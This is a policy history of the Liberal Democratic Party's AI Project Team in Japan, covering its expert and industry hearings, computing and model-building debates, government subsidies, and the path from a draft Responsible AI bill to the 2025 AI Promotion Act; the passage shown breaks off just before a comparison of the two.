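# The expert and industry hearings of the Liberal Democratic Party's AI Project Team in Japan, 2023 to 2025

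## The project team, its hearings and the people it heard

The Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AI was a group of lawmakers in Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed the country for most of the time since 1955. The party set up the team on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By late March 2024 the team had held at least 40 hearings, at which researchers, companies, lawyers and officials gave presentations. It set out its conclusions in two white papers, in April 2023 and April 2024. Both are party documents that make non-binding recommendations to the government.

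### A party body upstream of parliament

Most Japanese laws begin as cabinet bills that ministries draft. Before the cabinet sends a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, LDP lawmakers review it in the party's Policy Research Council and then in its General Council. By convention, the cabinet submits only bills that the party has cleared, and LDP members then vote for those bills. Much of the bargaining therefore happens before any parliamentary committee meets.

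A project team is one of the party's less formal policy units, a group of lawmakers with a chair and a topic. It cannot summon witnesses, take evidence under oath or introduce a bill. Officials come when it invites them because they will need the party's consent later. The AI team worked under the party's digital headquarters, which is part of the Policy Research Council, as the cover of the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024) ("Digital Nippon 2024") shows.

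The Policy Research Council approved the first white paper, and the team's chair, Masaaki Taira, announced on social media that it was now LDP policy. On 9 May 2023 the team submitted it to the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, together with a paper on blockchain policy from a sister team that Taira also chaired. These details come from a party news item and a post by Taira that the blogger nishio copied and machine-translated.

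DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, cited a report in the *Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun*, a Japanese industrial daily, that the lead on AI policy had moved from Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's ministry district, to Nagatacho, where parliament and the party headquarters stand. Politicians were now proposing policy instead of reviewing what ministries proposed. That is a fair description of spring 2023, but it overstates the separation between politicians and ministries. The Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency presented at the team's first meeting, and ministries returned for later ones.

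Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, chaired the team from the start. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and fellow member of the House, was its secretary-general, and Takuya Hirai headed the digital headquarters above the team. Taira joined the cabinet as digital minister in October 2024, and it is unclear who then chaired the team. According to Cabinet Office minutes from early 2025, he addressed a government panel on AI rules as minister and repeated the 2024 white paper's slogan that Japan should become the most AI-friendly country in the world.

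### What a hearing left behind

The team's lists give only the date, subject and presenter of each hearing. Typically two or three presenters spoke on a common theme, often a ministry first and then companies or researchers. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) ("AI White Paper 2024") describes the meetings as frank exchanges of views. The team did not record which lawmakers attended, what they asked, how long anyone spoke or whether reporters could stay. LDP policy meetings commonly admit cameras for the opening remarks and then close, but neither white paper states whether the team followed this practice.

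Neither paper contains a transcript. A line such as "27 July 2023, securing computing resources, Amazon Web Services Japan" shows that the company came and what the subject was, but not what the company asked for.

In the draft of its first paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), the team quoted three witnesses and dated each remark in a footnote. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo, told the second meeting that nearly all existing white-collar work would probably be affected. Kazuto Ataka of Keio University spoke that same day of an age of limitless machine-made content. On 14 March, Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, compared the moment to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. All three remarks are about the scale of the change, and none is a policy demand. In 2024, after almost five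 times as many meetings, the team quoted no witnesses.

The annexes of the 2024 paper reproduce an outline of the "Responsible AI" bill, a tentative draft law, and label it as an excerpt from the material of 16 February 2024, the day its drafters presented it. A chart of training data in the same annexes credits material from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). An AIST researcher spoke on 1 March 2024, but the caption does not link the chart to that date.

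Members' posts and press reports can fill gaps if used with care. A DIGITIMES report wrongly described witnesses as members of the team and gave the University of Tokyo as the affiliation of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. Bengio teaches in Montreal, and his only appearance in the lists came almost a year after the report.

### The first round, February and March 2023

The team held seven hearings before it wrote its first paper. The dates below come from the draft of 30 March 2023, which is stamped "strictly confidential" and is now on Taira's website.

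| Date (2023) | Theme | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe, lawyer |
| 17 February | Japan's strategy in the new era of AI | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University and Z Holdings |
| 22 February | Regulation in the new era | An association of AI contract-review firms; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | Progress and problems of AI; risk and governance | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
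| 14 March | Data and computing resources | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koiti Hasida, University of Tokyo |
| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

The draft's list misprints Ataka's given name, which is correct in the body text, and gives 17 March as a Tuesday when it was a Friday. The wrong weekday probably came from the row above.

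The group was small and fairly technical. Four of the fourteen entries are people from universities, and three are foreign companies: Microsoft, the AI-security firm Robust Intelligence, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer, was the only Japanese start-up to appear under its own name. The roles of witness and adviser overlapped from the start, because Sanbe, the lawyer at the opening meeting, also sat on the working group of outside specialists that helped draft the paper.

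The cover of the paper gives only "April 2023", but the file name of the final summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), includes the date 13 April. The team met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April, before the date on the summary but too late to influence the draft of 30 March. The team later put this meeting first on its second list.

### The second round, April 2023 to March 2024

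The second white paper, dated 11 April 2024, lists 33 numbered meetings in an annex, from the Altman session to a meeting on 21 March 2024. The team held 19 of them in 2023, with none in August, and the other 14 in the eight weeks from 26 January 2024, including seven in March. The faster pace in 2024 is consistent with the team gathering material for a text due in April.

These hearings covered a much wider range of subjects than the first round. In May and June 2023 the team heard about translation software, disinformation, public archives as training data, and the use of chatbots in Yokosuka's city hall. On 27 July the economy ministry, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft discussed the supply of computing power, and on 17 November the telecoms groups SoftBank and NTT described the models they were building. Matsuo and Joichi Ito returned on 28 November to discuss where Japan could win. The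 team heard Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer NVIDIA, on 4 December.

On 31 January 2024, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, explained European and American information law to the team. He returned on 16 February with four lawyers to present the draft bill. The AI Governance Association, an industry group, spoke on 21 February, followed by academic computer scientists on 29 February and 1 March, and banks and insurers on 5 March. Matsuo and Bengio spoke on 7 March about government policy for advanced AI systems.

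The team did not classify these presenters, so the table below sorts them by rules chosen for this report. Each speaker or organisation counts once per meeting, however many items it presented, and a delegation counts as one presenter. The Japanese arm of a foreign company counts as foreign. Researchers named individually in the list count as academics if they work at a university or a public institute.

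| Kind | Entries | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries and other national bodies | 32 | Internal affairs ministry (8 meetings), Cabinet Office (7), economy ministry (6), others |
| Foreign firms | 15 | OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Google twice each; Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA, IBM, Salesforce, Adobe, DeepL, Bain, Robust Intelligence |
| Large Japanese firms | 13 | Panasonic, NEC and its think tank, Nomura Research Institute, SoftBank, NTT, Fujitsu, Benesse, Deloitte Tohmatsu, four banks and insurers |
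| Academics and institute researchers | 12 | Eleven people; Matsuo twice |
| Japanese start-ups and smaller firms | 9 | ABEJA, Preferred Elements, Sakura Internet, CoeFont, Degas, Graffer, xID, THE GUILD, Bengo4.com |
| Local governments | 4 | Yokosuka, Osaka, Nishikawa and a consortium of municipalities |
| Associations and expert groups | 3 | BSA (a software industry lobby), the AI Governance Association, the drafters of the bill |
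| Total | 88 | |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Sakura Internet, a cloud provider, and Bengo4.com, a legal-services site, are listed companies and hardly start-ups, though they are far smaller than NTT. Deloitte Tohmatsu is the Japanese member of a global network and could go in either column. Moving such cases changes a row's count by one or two and doesn't affect the order of the top rows.

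Officials are by far the largest group. They presented at 14 of the 33 meetings, and at four of those, every speaker came from the national public sector. Many of the meetings were partly briefings, on the G7 summit, the American executive order on AI or the supplementary budget, so the total of 33 overstates how often the team consulted independent experts.

The list has 22 entries for Japanese companies and 15 for foreign ones. However, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA each had a meeting to themselves, and no Japanese company did. OpenAI and NVIDIA sent their chief executives. A company meeting the team alone probably had more time than one sharing a session with two others, but the list doesn't show whether it also had more influence.

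The team wrote in 2024 that it had exchanged views with more than 80 experts over the year, and singled out Altman, Huang and Bengio. The annex does not fully support that number. It names only 20 people, and the other entries are organisations. Excluding the national bodies leaves 56 entries, or 62 if each named member of the two group delegations is counted separately. To reach more than 80, the team presumably counted officials, or several people from each company.

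### After March 2024

The dated lists in the two white papers stop at 21 March 2024. For the period from then to the end of 2025, it is easier to establish what the party published than whom it heard. The digital headquarters published "Digital Nippon 2024", which covers data strategy, on 21 May 2024.

By December 2025 an AI/web3 subcommittee of the same headquarters was doing this work. That month it made an emergency proposal to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI models. The Cabinet Office's paper on the government's response, *自民党AI・WEB3小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, quotes the text. The subcommittee wanted the institute to grow from 30 staff to 60 as a first step. A 2026 conference programme, *AI & Blockchain*, lists Taira, by then a former minister, as the subcommittee's chair.

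The subcommittee's own white paper followed on 19 May 2026, though the English edition, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), has April on its cover. In the Japanese text, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the subcommittee looked back on three earlier white papers, which implies that a third came out after April 2024, most likely in 2025. The subcommittee again quoted a witness, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had told a hearing that the changes so far were only the prologue to an enormous transformation of human society. The passage does not date the hearing, which could have taken place in 2025 or early 2026.

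## What witnesses said about computing power and Japanese AI models

Much of the technical testimony dealt with whether Japan should train its own large AI models or build products on American ones. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its data well. For a large model, this requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Japan had few such chips in early 2023 and bought nearly all of them from NVIDIA.

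Most speakers, including Matsuo, had something to gain from the answer. His slides of April 2025 list an outside directorship at SoftBank Group since 2019, 35 start-ups from his laboratory and a partnership with Google.

| Hearing | Speaker | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | Yutaka Matsuo | SoftBank directorship; start-ups from his laboratory |
| 17 February 2023 | Kazuto Ataka | Senior strategist at Z Holdings, then the parent of Yahoo Japan and Line |
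| 14 March 2023 | Hiroaki Kitano | Runs research at Sony, which uses AI and owns music, films and games |
| 14 March 2023 | Toru Nishikawa | Preferred Networks designs AI chips and trains models |
| 23 March 2023 | Ren Ito | Stability AI releases models for others to build on |
| 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman | OpenAI sells access to its models |
| 27 July 2023 | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft | Both rent out computing power; Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor |
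| 7 September 2023 | Meta, NEC, ABEJA | Meta gives away its Llama models; NEC and ABEJA sell Japanese-language ones |
| 17 November 2023 | SoftBank, NTT | Both build models and run data centres |
| 28 November 2023 | Matsuo, Joichi Ito | Ito co-founded Digital Garage, which invests in start-ups |
| 4 December 2023 | Jensen Huang | NVIDIA sells the chips |
| 1 March 2024 | AIST, Sakura Internet, Satoshi Matsuoka | AIST and Matsuoka's centre run public supercomputers; Sakura rents out AI chips |

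### The argument from scale

Matsuo argued for the importance of model size at the second hearing. His slides on AI and Japan's strategy are probably the ones he showed there, since their file name includes the hearing's date. He called the scaling law extremely important. Under this law, accuracy keeps rising as data, computing power and parameters grow. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, which he thought had cost between several hundred million and several billion yen to train. Google's PaLM had reached 540 billion parameters by April 2022. He concluded that the contest had become entirely a war of scale.

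Six weeks later, in a paper for a government council on economic policy, Matsuo (2023) wrote that Microsoft had put 1 trillion yen into OpenAI, Google had declared an internal emergency, and the big technology companies had gone into "combat mode". This supports two opposite policies, because if scale decides everything, Japan has to either spend heavily or give up on building the largest models and use other people's.

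In the Liberal Democratic Party's draft of 30 March 2023, the team wrote that foundation models, the broadly trained models behind services such as ChatGPT, improve dramatically once the computation used in training reaches 10^22 to 10^24 "Training FLOPS". It cited no study, but the range and the measure match those in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues. A few weeks after the draft, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these sudden improvements result from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under a smoother measure. The threshold was therefore less certain than the team suggested, though the broader point that larger models perform better didn't depend on it.

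The English version of the 2023 paper wrongly gives the range in operations per second. It is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" usually means a count of operations and "FLOPS" a rate. The training time is the total divided by the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak reached in practice.

Take 1,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 teraflops (312 trillion operations per second), running at 40% of that peak:

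1,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.25 × 10^17 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.25 × 10^17) ≈ 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

The same machines would take about 22 hours to perform 10^22 operations, the bottom of the range, and about four weeks to perform the roughly 3 × 10^23 needed to train GPT-3. These times fit the team's remark that a single training run often lasts months and developers have to repeat it. If 10^24 were instead the number of operations per second, it would equal a million exaflops, about 17,000 times the AI computing capacity that Japan's economy ministry expects its main subsidy programme to have built by March 2028.

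### Building on foreign models

The main argument for using American models was that it would save time. A Japanese company could pay to use a leading model immediately and spend its own money on products. The team argued in the Liberal Democratic Party's draft that companies and researchers would learn the technology quickly by building services on it, and could later sell those services abroad. They could also become more than customers by joining the developer communities around foreign models.

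The team reported that many of the experts it had consulted, inside and outside its meetings, agreed that Japan would struggle in the short term to build a competitive foundation model with domestic resources alone. That doesn't rule out a Japanese model that runs on foreign chips or starts from a foreign open model. The team didn't name the experts, so the view can't be attributed to Ataka, Kitano or anyone else in the first round.

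Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the project team on 10 April 2023 and, according to Japanese press reports, made seven proposals. They included giving Japanese material more weight in training, looking at ways to keep sensitive data in Japan, offering early access to features such as GPT-4's image analysis, expanding OpenAI's presence in the country and helping to train young researchers. These measures would all have made an American model more useful in Japan without producing a Japanese one. OpenAI opened a Tokyo office, its first in Asia, in April 2024.

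The draft white paper that predates Altman's visit already urged the government to supply Japanese data to both domestic and foreign models, so the white paper's recommendation on Japanese training data did not come from him. The draft gave the example of a foreign image generator trained on too little material about Japan to depict it properly. Ren Ito, whose company made the best-known open image generator, had spoken a week earlier, but the team did not attribute the example to him.

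Matsuo talked of a war of scale, but he also argued, in a second paper for the economic council on 25 April 2023, that generative AI could greatly raise productivity and that Japan should use it in many ways (Matsuo, 2023). That summer Akihisa Shiozaki, the team's secretary-general, spoke about its proposals at a Tokyo conference. The blogger nishio, in *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, copied the headline of CNET Japan's report on the talk, which concerned a "Japanese ChatGPT". The Yamato was the largest battleship ever built, and American aircraft sank it in 1945. Shiozaki presumably meant that Japan should not put its resources into one enormous national model.

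Relying on foreign models is risky because a supplier can raise prices, withdraw a model or neglect the Japanese language, and its customers learn little about how to train one. The team accepted enough of this argument to recommend in 2023 that Japan keep investing in the basic ability to build models at home while actively using overseas platforms.

### Domestic models and domestic machines

The team's argument for building AI models in Japan was based on skills more than national pride. People learn to train large models by training them, and the team wanted young researchers and engineers to have that chance. A year later, in the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 white paper, the team said that without domestic research, Japan would be slower to use AI, its industries would weaken, its academic field would decline, and nobody in the country would be able to inspect the risks. The team also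 wanted the computers to be located in Japan to protect important data, speed up service and keep computing power available in an emergency.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day of Kitano and Nishikawa's hearing. Two weeks later, the draft proposed a shared national computing facility, open to companies and researchers and modelled on the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a public AI supercomputer run by AIST. It also called for support for chip design. For comparison, the team cited an American plan to spend $2.6 billion on computing and data for AI research and a British plan to spend £900 million on supercomputing.

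The government soon took a similar position. Its draft 2023 innovation strategy also promised to strengthen domestic development of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023*. On 27 July, the team took up the shortage of computing power. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were selling an obvious remedy, since renting computing power from them is quicker than building a data centre.

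Huang's interests fitted well with those of the witnesses who wanted Japan to build its own models, because doing so requires domestic data centres, which NVIDIA supplies with chips. After meeting Prime Minister Kishida on the day of his hearing, Huang told reporters that NVIDIA would do its best to give Japan's orders priority despite very high demand. This eased the shortage but increased Japan's reliance on one supplier.

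The hearing on 1 March 2024 matched the team's later recommendations more closely than any other. The speakers were Sakura Internet, Jun'ichi Tsujii of AIST, and Satoshi Matsuoka, whose centre at the RIKEN research institute runs Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. Six weeks later the team recommended expanding ABCI, starting work on a successor to Fugaku that would be good at AI as well as simulation, and using public finance to attract private investment in data centres. It also asked the government to secure electricity, especially from low-carbon sources, quickly and cheaply. All three speakers stood to benefit. ABCI was already in the 2023 draft, so that item can't have originated at the hearing, but the items on the successor to Fugaku, data centres and electricity were new.

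In a chart of computing resources in the Liberal Democratic Party's English summary, *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), the team described the training hardware market as an oligopoly and complained of too few data centres, a weak power grid and high building costs. The foot of the page credits AIST, but in the Japanese original that credit applies only to the chart of training data, so it does not show that AIST supplied the complaint about oligopoly.

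### Smaller and specialised models

When SoftBank and NTT spoke to the team on 17 November 2023, SoftBank had just announced plans for a model with 350 billion parameters, and NTT had announced one with 7 billion, called tsuzumi. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Training a model of NTT's size on 1 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^22 operations, or four days on the 1,000 A100s. A model of SoftBank's size would need about 2 × 10^24, or more than six months on the same chips.

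A small model is also cheaper to run, and a company can keep it on its own premises with its confidential data. In the annexes of the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 paper, the team argued that there was still no settled method for building large models. It favoured techniques that use computing power more efficiently. One is retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents instead of learning their contents. Another is the mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each input. The team noted that Japanese text is scarcer than English text, but that manufacturers and hospitals hold good images and sound recordings, for which language is less of a barrier.

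Matsuo had moved in this direction by May 2024. In slides for the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert panel, Matsuo proposed models for medicine, law and manufacturing, a shared platform for robot data, and a joint model with Singapore for Japanese and the languages of South-East Asia. Matsuo also suggested that data centres near power stations could train models on surplus renewable energy, since training can stop at any moment and resume from a saved state.

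The same slides include results that weaken the case for specialised models in medicine, one of Matsuo's own target fields. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4, a larger general model, scored 90.2%, while Google's medical model scored 85.4% and the open medical model Meditron scored 70.2%. A specialised model can still be the better choice where the data is private or the model has to run on a small machine.

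The team wanted Japan to catch up with the large American models while companies tried smaller ones, and it warned that little time remained.

### What the government paid for

Matsuo said the government's AI budget for fiscal 2024 was 164 billion yen, 44% more than the year before. The government was paying a third to a half of major providers' costs for installing computing capacity, and had spent more than 40 billion yen on such capacity in fiscal 2023. Matsuo chaired the council, so he was partly assessing his own work when he told it that Japan had kept making the best possible moves.

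Public machines also helped developers. MEXT's *How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024) describes an AIST programme that let them reserve 40 to 80 ABCI nodes for up to 60 days. If these were the nodes with eight A100s each, the largest reservation would allow about 4 × 10^23 operations at 40% of peak, slightly more than training GPT-3 had required four years earlier.

The economy ministry's main programme for models is the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which it launched in February 2024. It helps developers pay for computing power, find data and share what they learn. The economy ministry's slides of November 2025 describe three rounds:

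| Round | Recipients | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | February to August 2024 | Basic skill in building language models |
| 2 | 19 | October 2024 to April 2025 | Several kinds of data, cheaper operation, specialised fields |
| 3 | 24 | August 2025 to February 2026 | Models for practical use, preferably tested with users |

In its first round, the programme to build Japanese models subsidised computing only on two American services, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. Google and Microsoft had both appeared before the team in 2023. Later rounds allowed any provider. The first recipients included ABEJA, Preferred Elements (a subsidiary of Preferred Networks) and the University of Tokyo, where Matsuo's laboratory led the project. According to the ministry, more than 300 people gained experience of building models in the first round, the benefit that advocates of domestic development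 had promised.

By March 2025 subsidised companies had also installed about 9.8 exaflops of computing capacity in Japan for a wide range of AI developers, and the ministry expected 60 exaflops by the end of fiscal 2027. According to its slides, a SoftBank data centre in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, will cost more than 65 billion yen, with the state paying up to 30 billion. Applications for that subsidy closed five weeks before SoftBank spoke to the team.

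At 40% of peak, 9.8 exaflops would perform 10^24 operations in three days. This figure is theoretical because the chips belong to several companies and the ministry doesn't give the numerical precision behind its total. Still, the scarcity the team described in 2023 had eased considerably. But the leading developers had moved to larger training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would occupy all 9.8 exaflops for two months at the same rate.

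Japan gained control over where the new machines are located and who may use them, but it still depends heavily on foreign suppliers for the most important part, the chips. The ministry's slides list recent purchases by Sakura Internet, SoftBank, GMO and Highreso, all of NVIDIA chips. SoftBank had installed more than 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips by July 2025. The ministry is now setting up a test facility where AI developers can try chips from several makers, starting from the current version of ABCI.

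The sums have since grown much larger. The government plans to provide more than 10 trillion yen for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030, with about 6 trillion in subsidies and contracts and over 4 trillion in investment and loan guarantees. Much of this is for making chips, so the draft budget for fiscal 2026 is a better guide to spending on models. In that budget, the economy ministry set aside 387.3 billion yen for domestic foundation models, data infrastructure and AI for robots and other machines, Bloomberg reported in December 2025. In April 2026 the party prepared a proposal asking the government to invest a further 1 trillion yen over five years in AI for science and technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*.

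This spending has not settled the original argument, because the government has backed large models, small models and applications at the same time. But in its national AI plan, the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026) identified slow adoption as a major bottleneck for AI development in Japan. Advocates of applications had made a similar argument in 2023. They said that without users, Japanese developers lack the data and customers they need to improve their models, however many chips the state helps them buy.

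## What witnesses said about regulation

Japan had no general AI law when the hearings began. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) lists at least five sets of voluntary AI principles or guidelines that Japanese government bodies drafted or issued between 2017 and 2022. In the debate around the hearings, several companies wanted to keep relying on such guidelines (soft law) and on existing legislation. Sellers of some new AI services worried more about old laws that might forbid their products. A group of the team's advisers proposed binding duties (hard law) for developers of the most powerful models.

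For the main sessions, the meeting lists record only these subjects:

| Hearing | Speaker | Recorded subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2023 | AI contract-review association | Regulation in the new era of AI |
| 3 March 2023 | Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence | AI risk and governance |
| 25 May 2023 | BSA, the software lobby | Regulation in the new era of AI |
| 18 July 2023 | Robust Intelligence | AI risk and third-party certification |
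| 10 October 2023 | Google | Google's work on responsible AI |
| 8 February 2024 | OpenAI | Latest products, uses and plans |
| 21 February 2024 | AI Governance Association | AI governance |
| 7 March 2024 | Yutaka Matsuo, Yoshua Bengio | Government policy for advanced AI systems |

OpenAI spoke about its products, so its session hardly counts as testimony on regulation. Robust Intelligence sold tests of AI models and stood to gain from certification, but the list doesn't show whether it wanted certification to be compulsory. The only evidence of most of these speakers' views is what they said elsewhere.

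### Old laws and new services

Article 72 of the Attorney Act bars non-lawyers from handling legal matters for payment, and it was unclear whether the ban covered the software sold by contract-review companies. In November 2022, three months before the LDP hearing, Takayuki Matsuo and Nozomu Tsunoda put the association's case to a government regulatory-reform group in *契約自動レビューシステムと弁護士法72条に関して*. Tsunoda also ran LegalForce, which sold such software.

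They explained that their products compared a contract's wording with material prepared under lawyers' supervision, then displayed general notes and model clauses. They said people were mistaken to think that software given enough contracts would learn by itself to review them correctly. Their defence therefore depended on the software's limits. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, and this defence is harder to make for a model that can write its own legal analysis.

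The Justice Ministry issued a guideline in August 2023, which *Corporate Legal Affairs and AI* (Tsunoda 2024) describes as the first official position on the question. The association had already gone to the government directly, so the LDP hearing was at most one of several influences. According to Cabinet Office minutes, such services were widespread in January 2026, but their sellers and users were still asking what the law allowed.

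In the Liberal Democratic Party's draft of March 2023, the team supported this kind of reform. It complained that new AI businesses often ran into vested interests, and it wanted faster use of two existing procedures, one that lets companies ask in advance whether a plan is legal and another that allows trials under relaxed rules. The team also backed the Digital Agency's review of laws that require paper documents, visual checks or a person on site. It later recommended both these reforms and binding duties for the largest developers, which do not conflict.

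### The case for alignment with Europe and America

Hiroyuki Sanbe, the lawyer at the team's first meeting, worried about Japan's isolation. Three weeks after that meeting, he told a business association that the EU, the United States and Canada had similar AI bills, and asked whether Japan would join them or go its own way (Sanbe 2023, *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*). He noted that some people in Japan had urged the EU to rely on guidelines but had not made the same argument to the United States. The agreement among democracies was weaker than it looked, because the US Congress never passed comprehensive AI legislation.

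The team made a similar argument in its first white paper, which Sanbe helped to draft. The team warned that the risk of deliberately choosing a framework entirely unlike those of Europe and America would "eventually" outweigh the benefits. The English version uses the more urgent "in the near future". The team's reasons were that AI services cross borders, most leading models came from Western platforms, and security risks were growing.

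It recommended that the government study measures, including legislation, against serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democratic processes. It also warned that legislation alone could not keep up with the technology.

### The Responsible AI bill

In February 2024, Naoto Ikegai and four lawyers, all volunteers from the working group, brought the team a draft bill tentatively titled "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". The lawyers included Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, and three of the four had worked on the 2023 paper. *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), a newsletter from Sanbe's law firm, Atsumi & Sakai, correctly calls the draft a private proposal.

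The drafters' slides, on the website of the Liberal Democratic Party team's chair, describe two dangers of having no such law. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan. (Japan started this G7 initiative in 2023, and it produced a voluntary code for AI developers.) The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's training data or security, so it cannot assess the risk. In the second, an American company normally shares information voluntarily, but when something goes wrong, it deals first with the American and European authorities that can compel it to answer. Japan gets less information and gets it later.

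The bill had five parts:

1. The state would promote the use of AI, fund research and training, and strengthen the AI Safety Institute.
2. The state would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes.
3. Designated developers would have to make arrangements for seven tasks, including safety tests in high-risk areas, protection of unreleased model weights (a trained model's parameters), and publication of a model's abilities and limits.
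4. They would report regularly to the state or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute. The state would publish its assessment and could demand corrections. After a breach or an incident, it could require further reports and inspect premises.
5. The state could impose financial or criminal penalties.

The seven duties came from eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the White House in 2023. The drafters left out the eighth, a promise to build AI that helps solve society's greatest problems. The law would state the duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Japan already used this approach, called co-regulation, for large digital platforms.

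The drafters had not yet chosen a measure of scale, set the size of fines or decided whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan. The slides are also inconsistent about penalties. On one slide, penalties apply to breaches of the reporting duty or of government orders, while on the summary slide they apply to breaches of duties in general. The team reprinted the broader version in its 2024 white paper.

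A Japanese law that used the EU's threshold for model scale would at first have applied mainly to foreign developers. The Cabinet Office explains that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, for example those trained with more than 10^25 operations. By the earlier estimate, SoftBank's planned model would have needed about a fifth of that.

One of the drafters' main arguments was that Europe, America and China were all moving to binding law. The argument was weakest for America, where they acknowledged that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies. To show that companies would face binding rules there, they cited a proposed regulation that would require cloud providers to report certain transactions.

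### The second white paper

Bengio and Matsuo spoke three weeks after the bill's presentation. Bengio had already called for regulation elsewhere, including before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Matsuo's position is less clear. In slides from May 2024, Matsuo Lab listed the AI Safety Institute and the government's AI guidelines for business as Japan's response to risk, and neither imposes binding duties on developers.

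In the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 white paper, the team noted that experts around the world were warning of general AI that humans could no longer control, but it did not name them. The team may well have had Bengio in mind, but many other scientists were saying the same thing, and the passage can't be traced to his hearing.

The team kept voluntary guidelines as the basis of its policy because it feared that rigid rules would fall behind the technology. It also said the government should establish the minimum necessary legal framework for models with extremely high risks, drawing on the ideas in the bill. In the first chapter, the team wrote only that such legislation needed to be considered, but in the third it called binding duties on safety and transparency necessary.

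The recommendations did not mention the bill's inspections or fines. The team left the government to decide, in light of developments abroad, whom the law would cover and what it would require. It also asked for a review of existing laws on medicine, finance and self-driving cars, where a malfunction could do serious harm.

In May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team published a paper on AI rules with a section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. According to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, both the Strategy Team's paper and the February bill recommended new regulation of large foundation models.

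### What companies told the government

On 12 September 2024 the AI policy study group, a panel under the government's AI Strategy Council, heard from five companies and a professor. The Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) summarises the meeting. The companies discussed AI rules in general rather than responding to the February bill, and their statements are not evidence of what any of them had told the LDP team.

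Google wanted the government to improve existing law and add rules only where it found gaps. Each regulator would oversee AI in its own field, and a central body would collect what they learned. Google argued that rules should focus on how people use a model, because a general model has too many uses for a single approach. When a panel member asked about AI far more intelligent than humans, Google replied that the field was at an early stage, that there was no agreement on when such AI could be said to have arrived, and that research should come first.

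Meta argued that the developer of a model should not be liable when another company misuses it. NTT favoured guidelines, followed by legislation where actual cases of harm showed a need. It preferred banning specific harmful practices to listing requirements that companies must meet in advance, because it thought such a list would become excessive. The banking group Sumitomo Mitsui asked that any Japanese law be consistent with foreign ones.

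Microsoft, by contrast, proposed that developers of very high-risk models be required to notify the government. It also proposed licensing the companies that run the computing infrastructure, which could then check that developers had given notice. Microsoft favoured a threshold based on computing power because infrastructure providers can measure it without examining the model. The licence requirement went further than anything in the February bill. It would have burdened Microsoft, which runs such infrastructure, but it could also have kept out smaller competitors.

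### The AI Promotion Act

On 4 February 2025, the study group adopted an interim report that proposed relying on existing laws and voluntary action by companies. It also proposed a stronger central body in government, a national strategy, official guidelines, and powers to collect information and advise businesses. According to the group's summary, the government should take these steps and then keep studying whether it needs further rules.

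The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Act allows a comparison with the bill:

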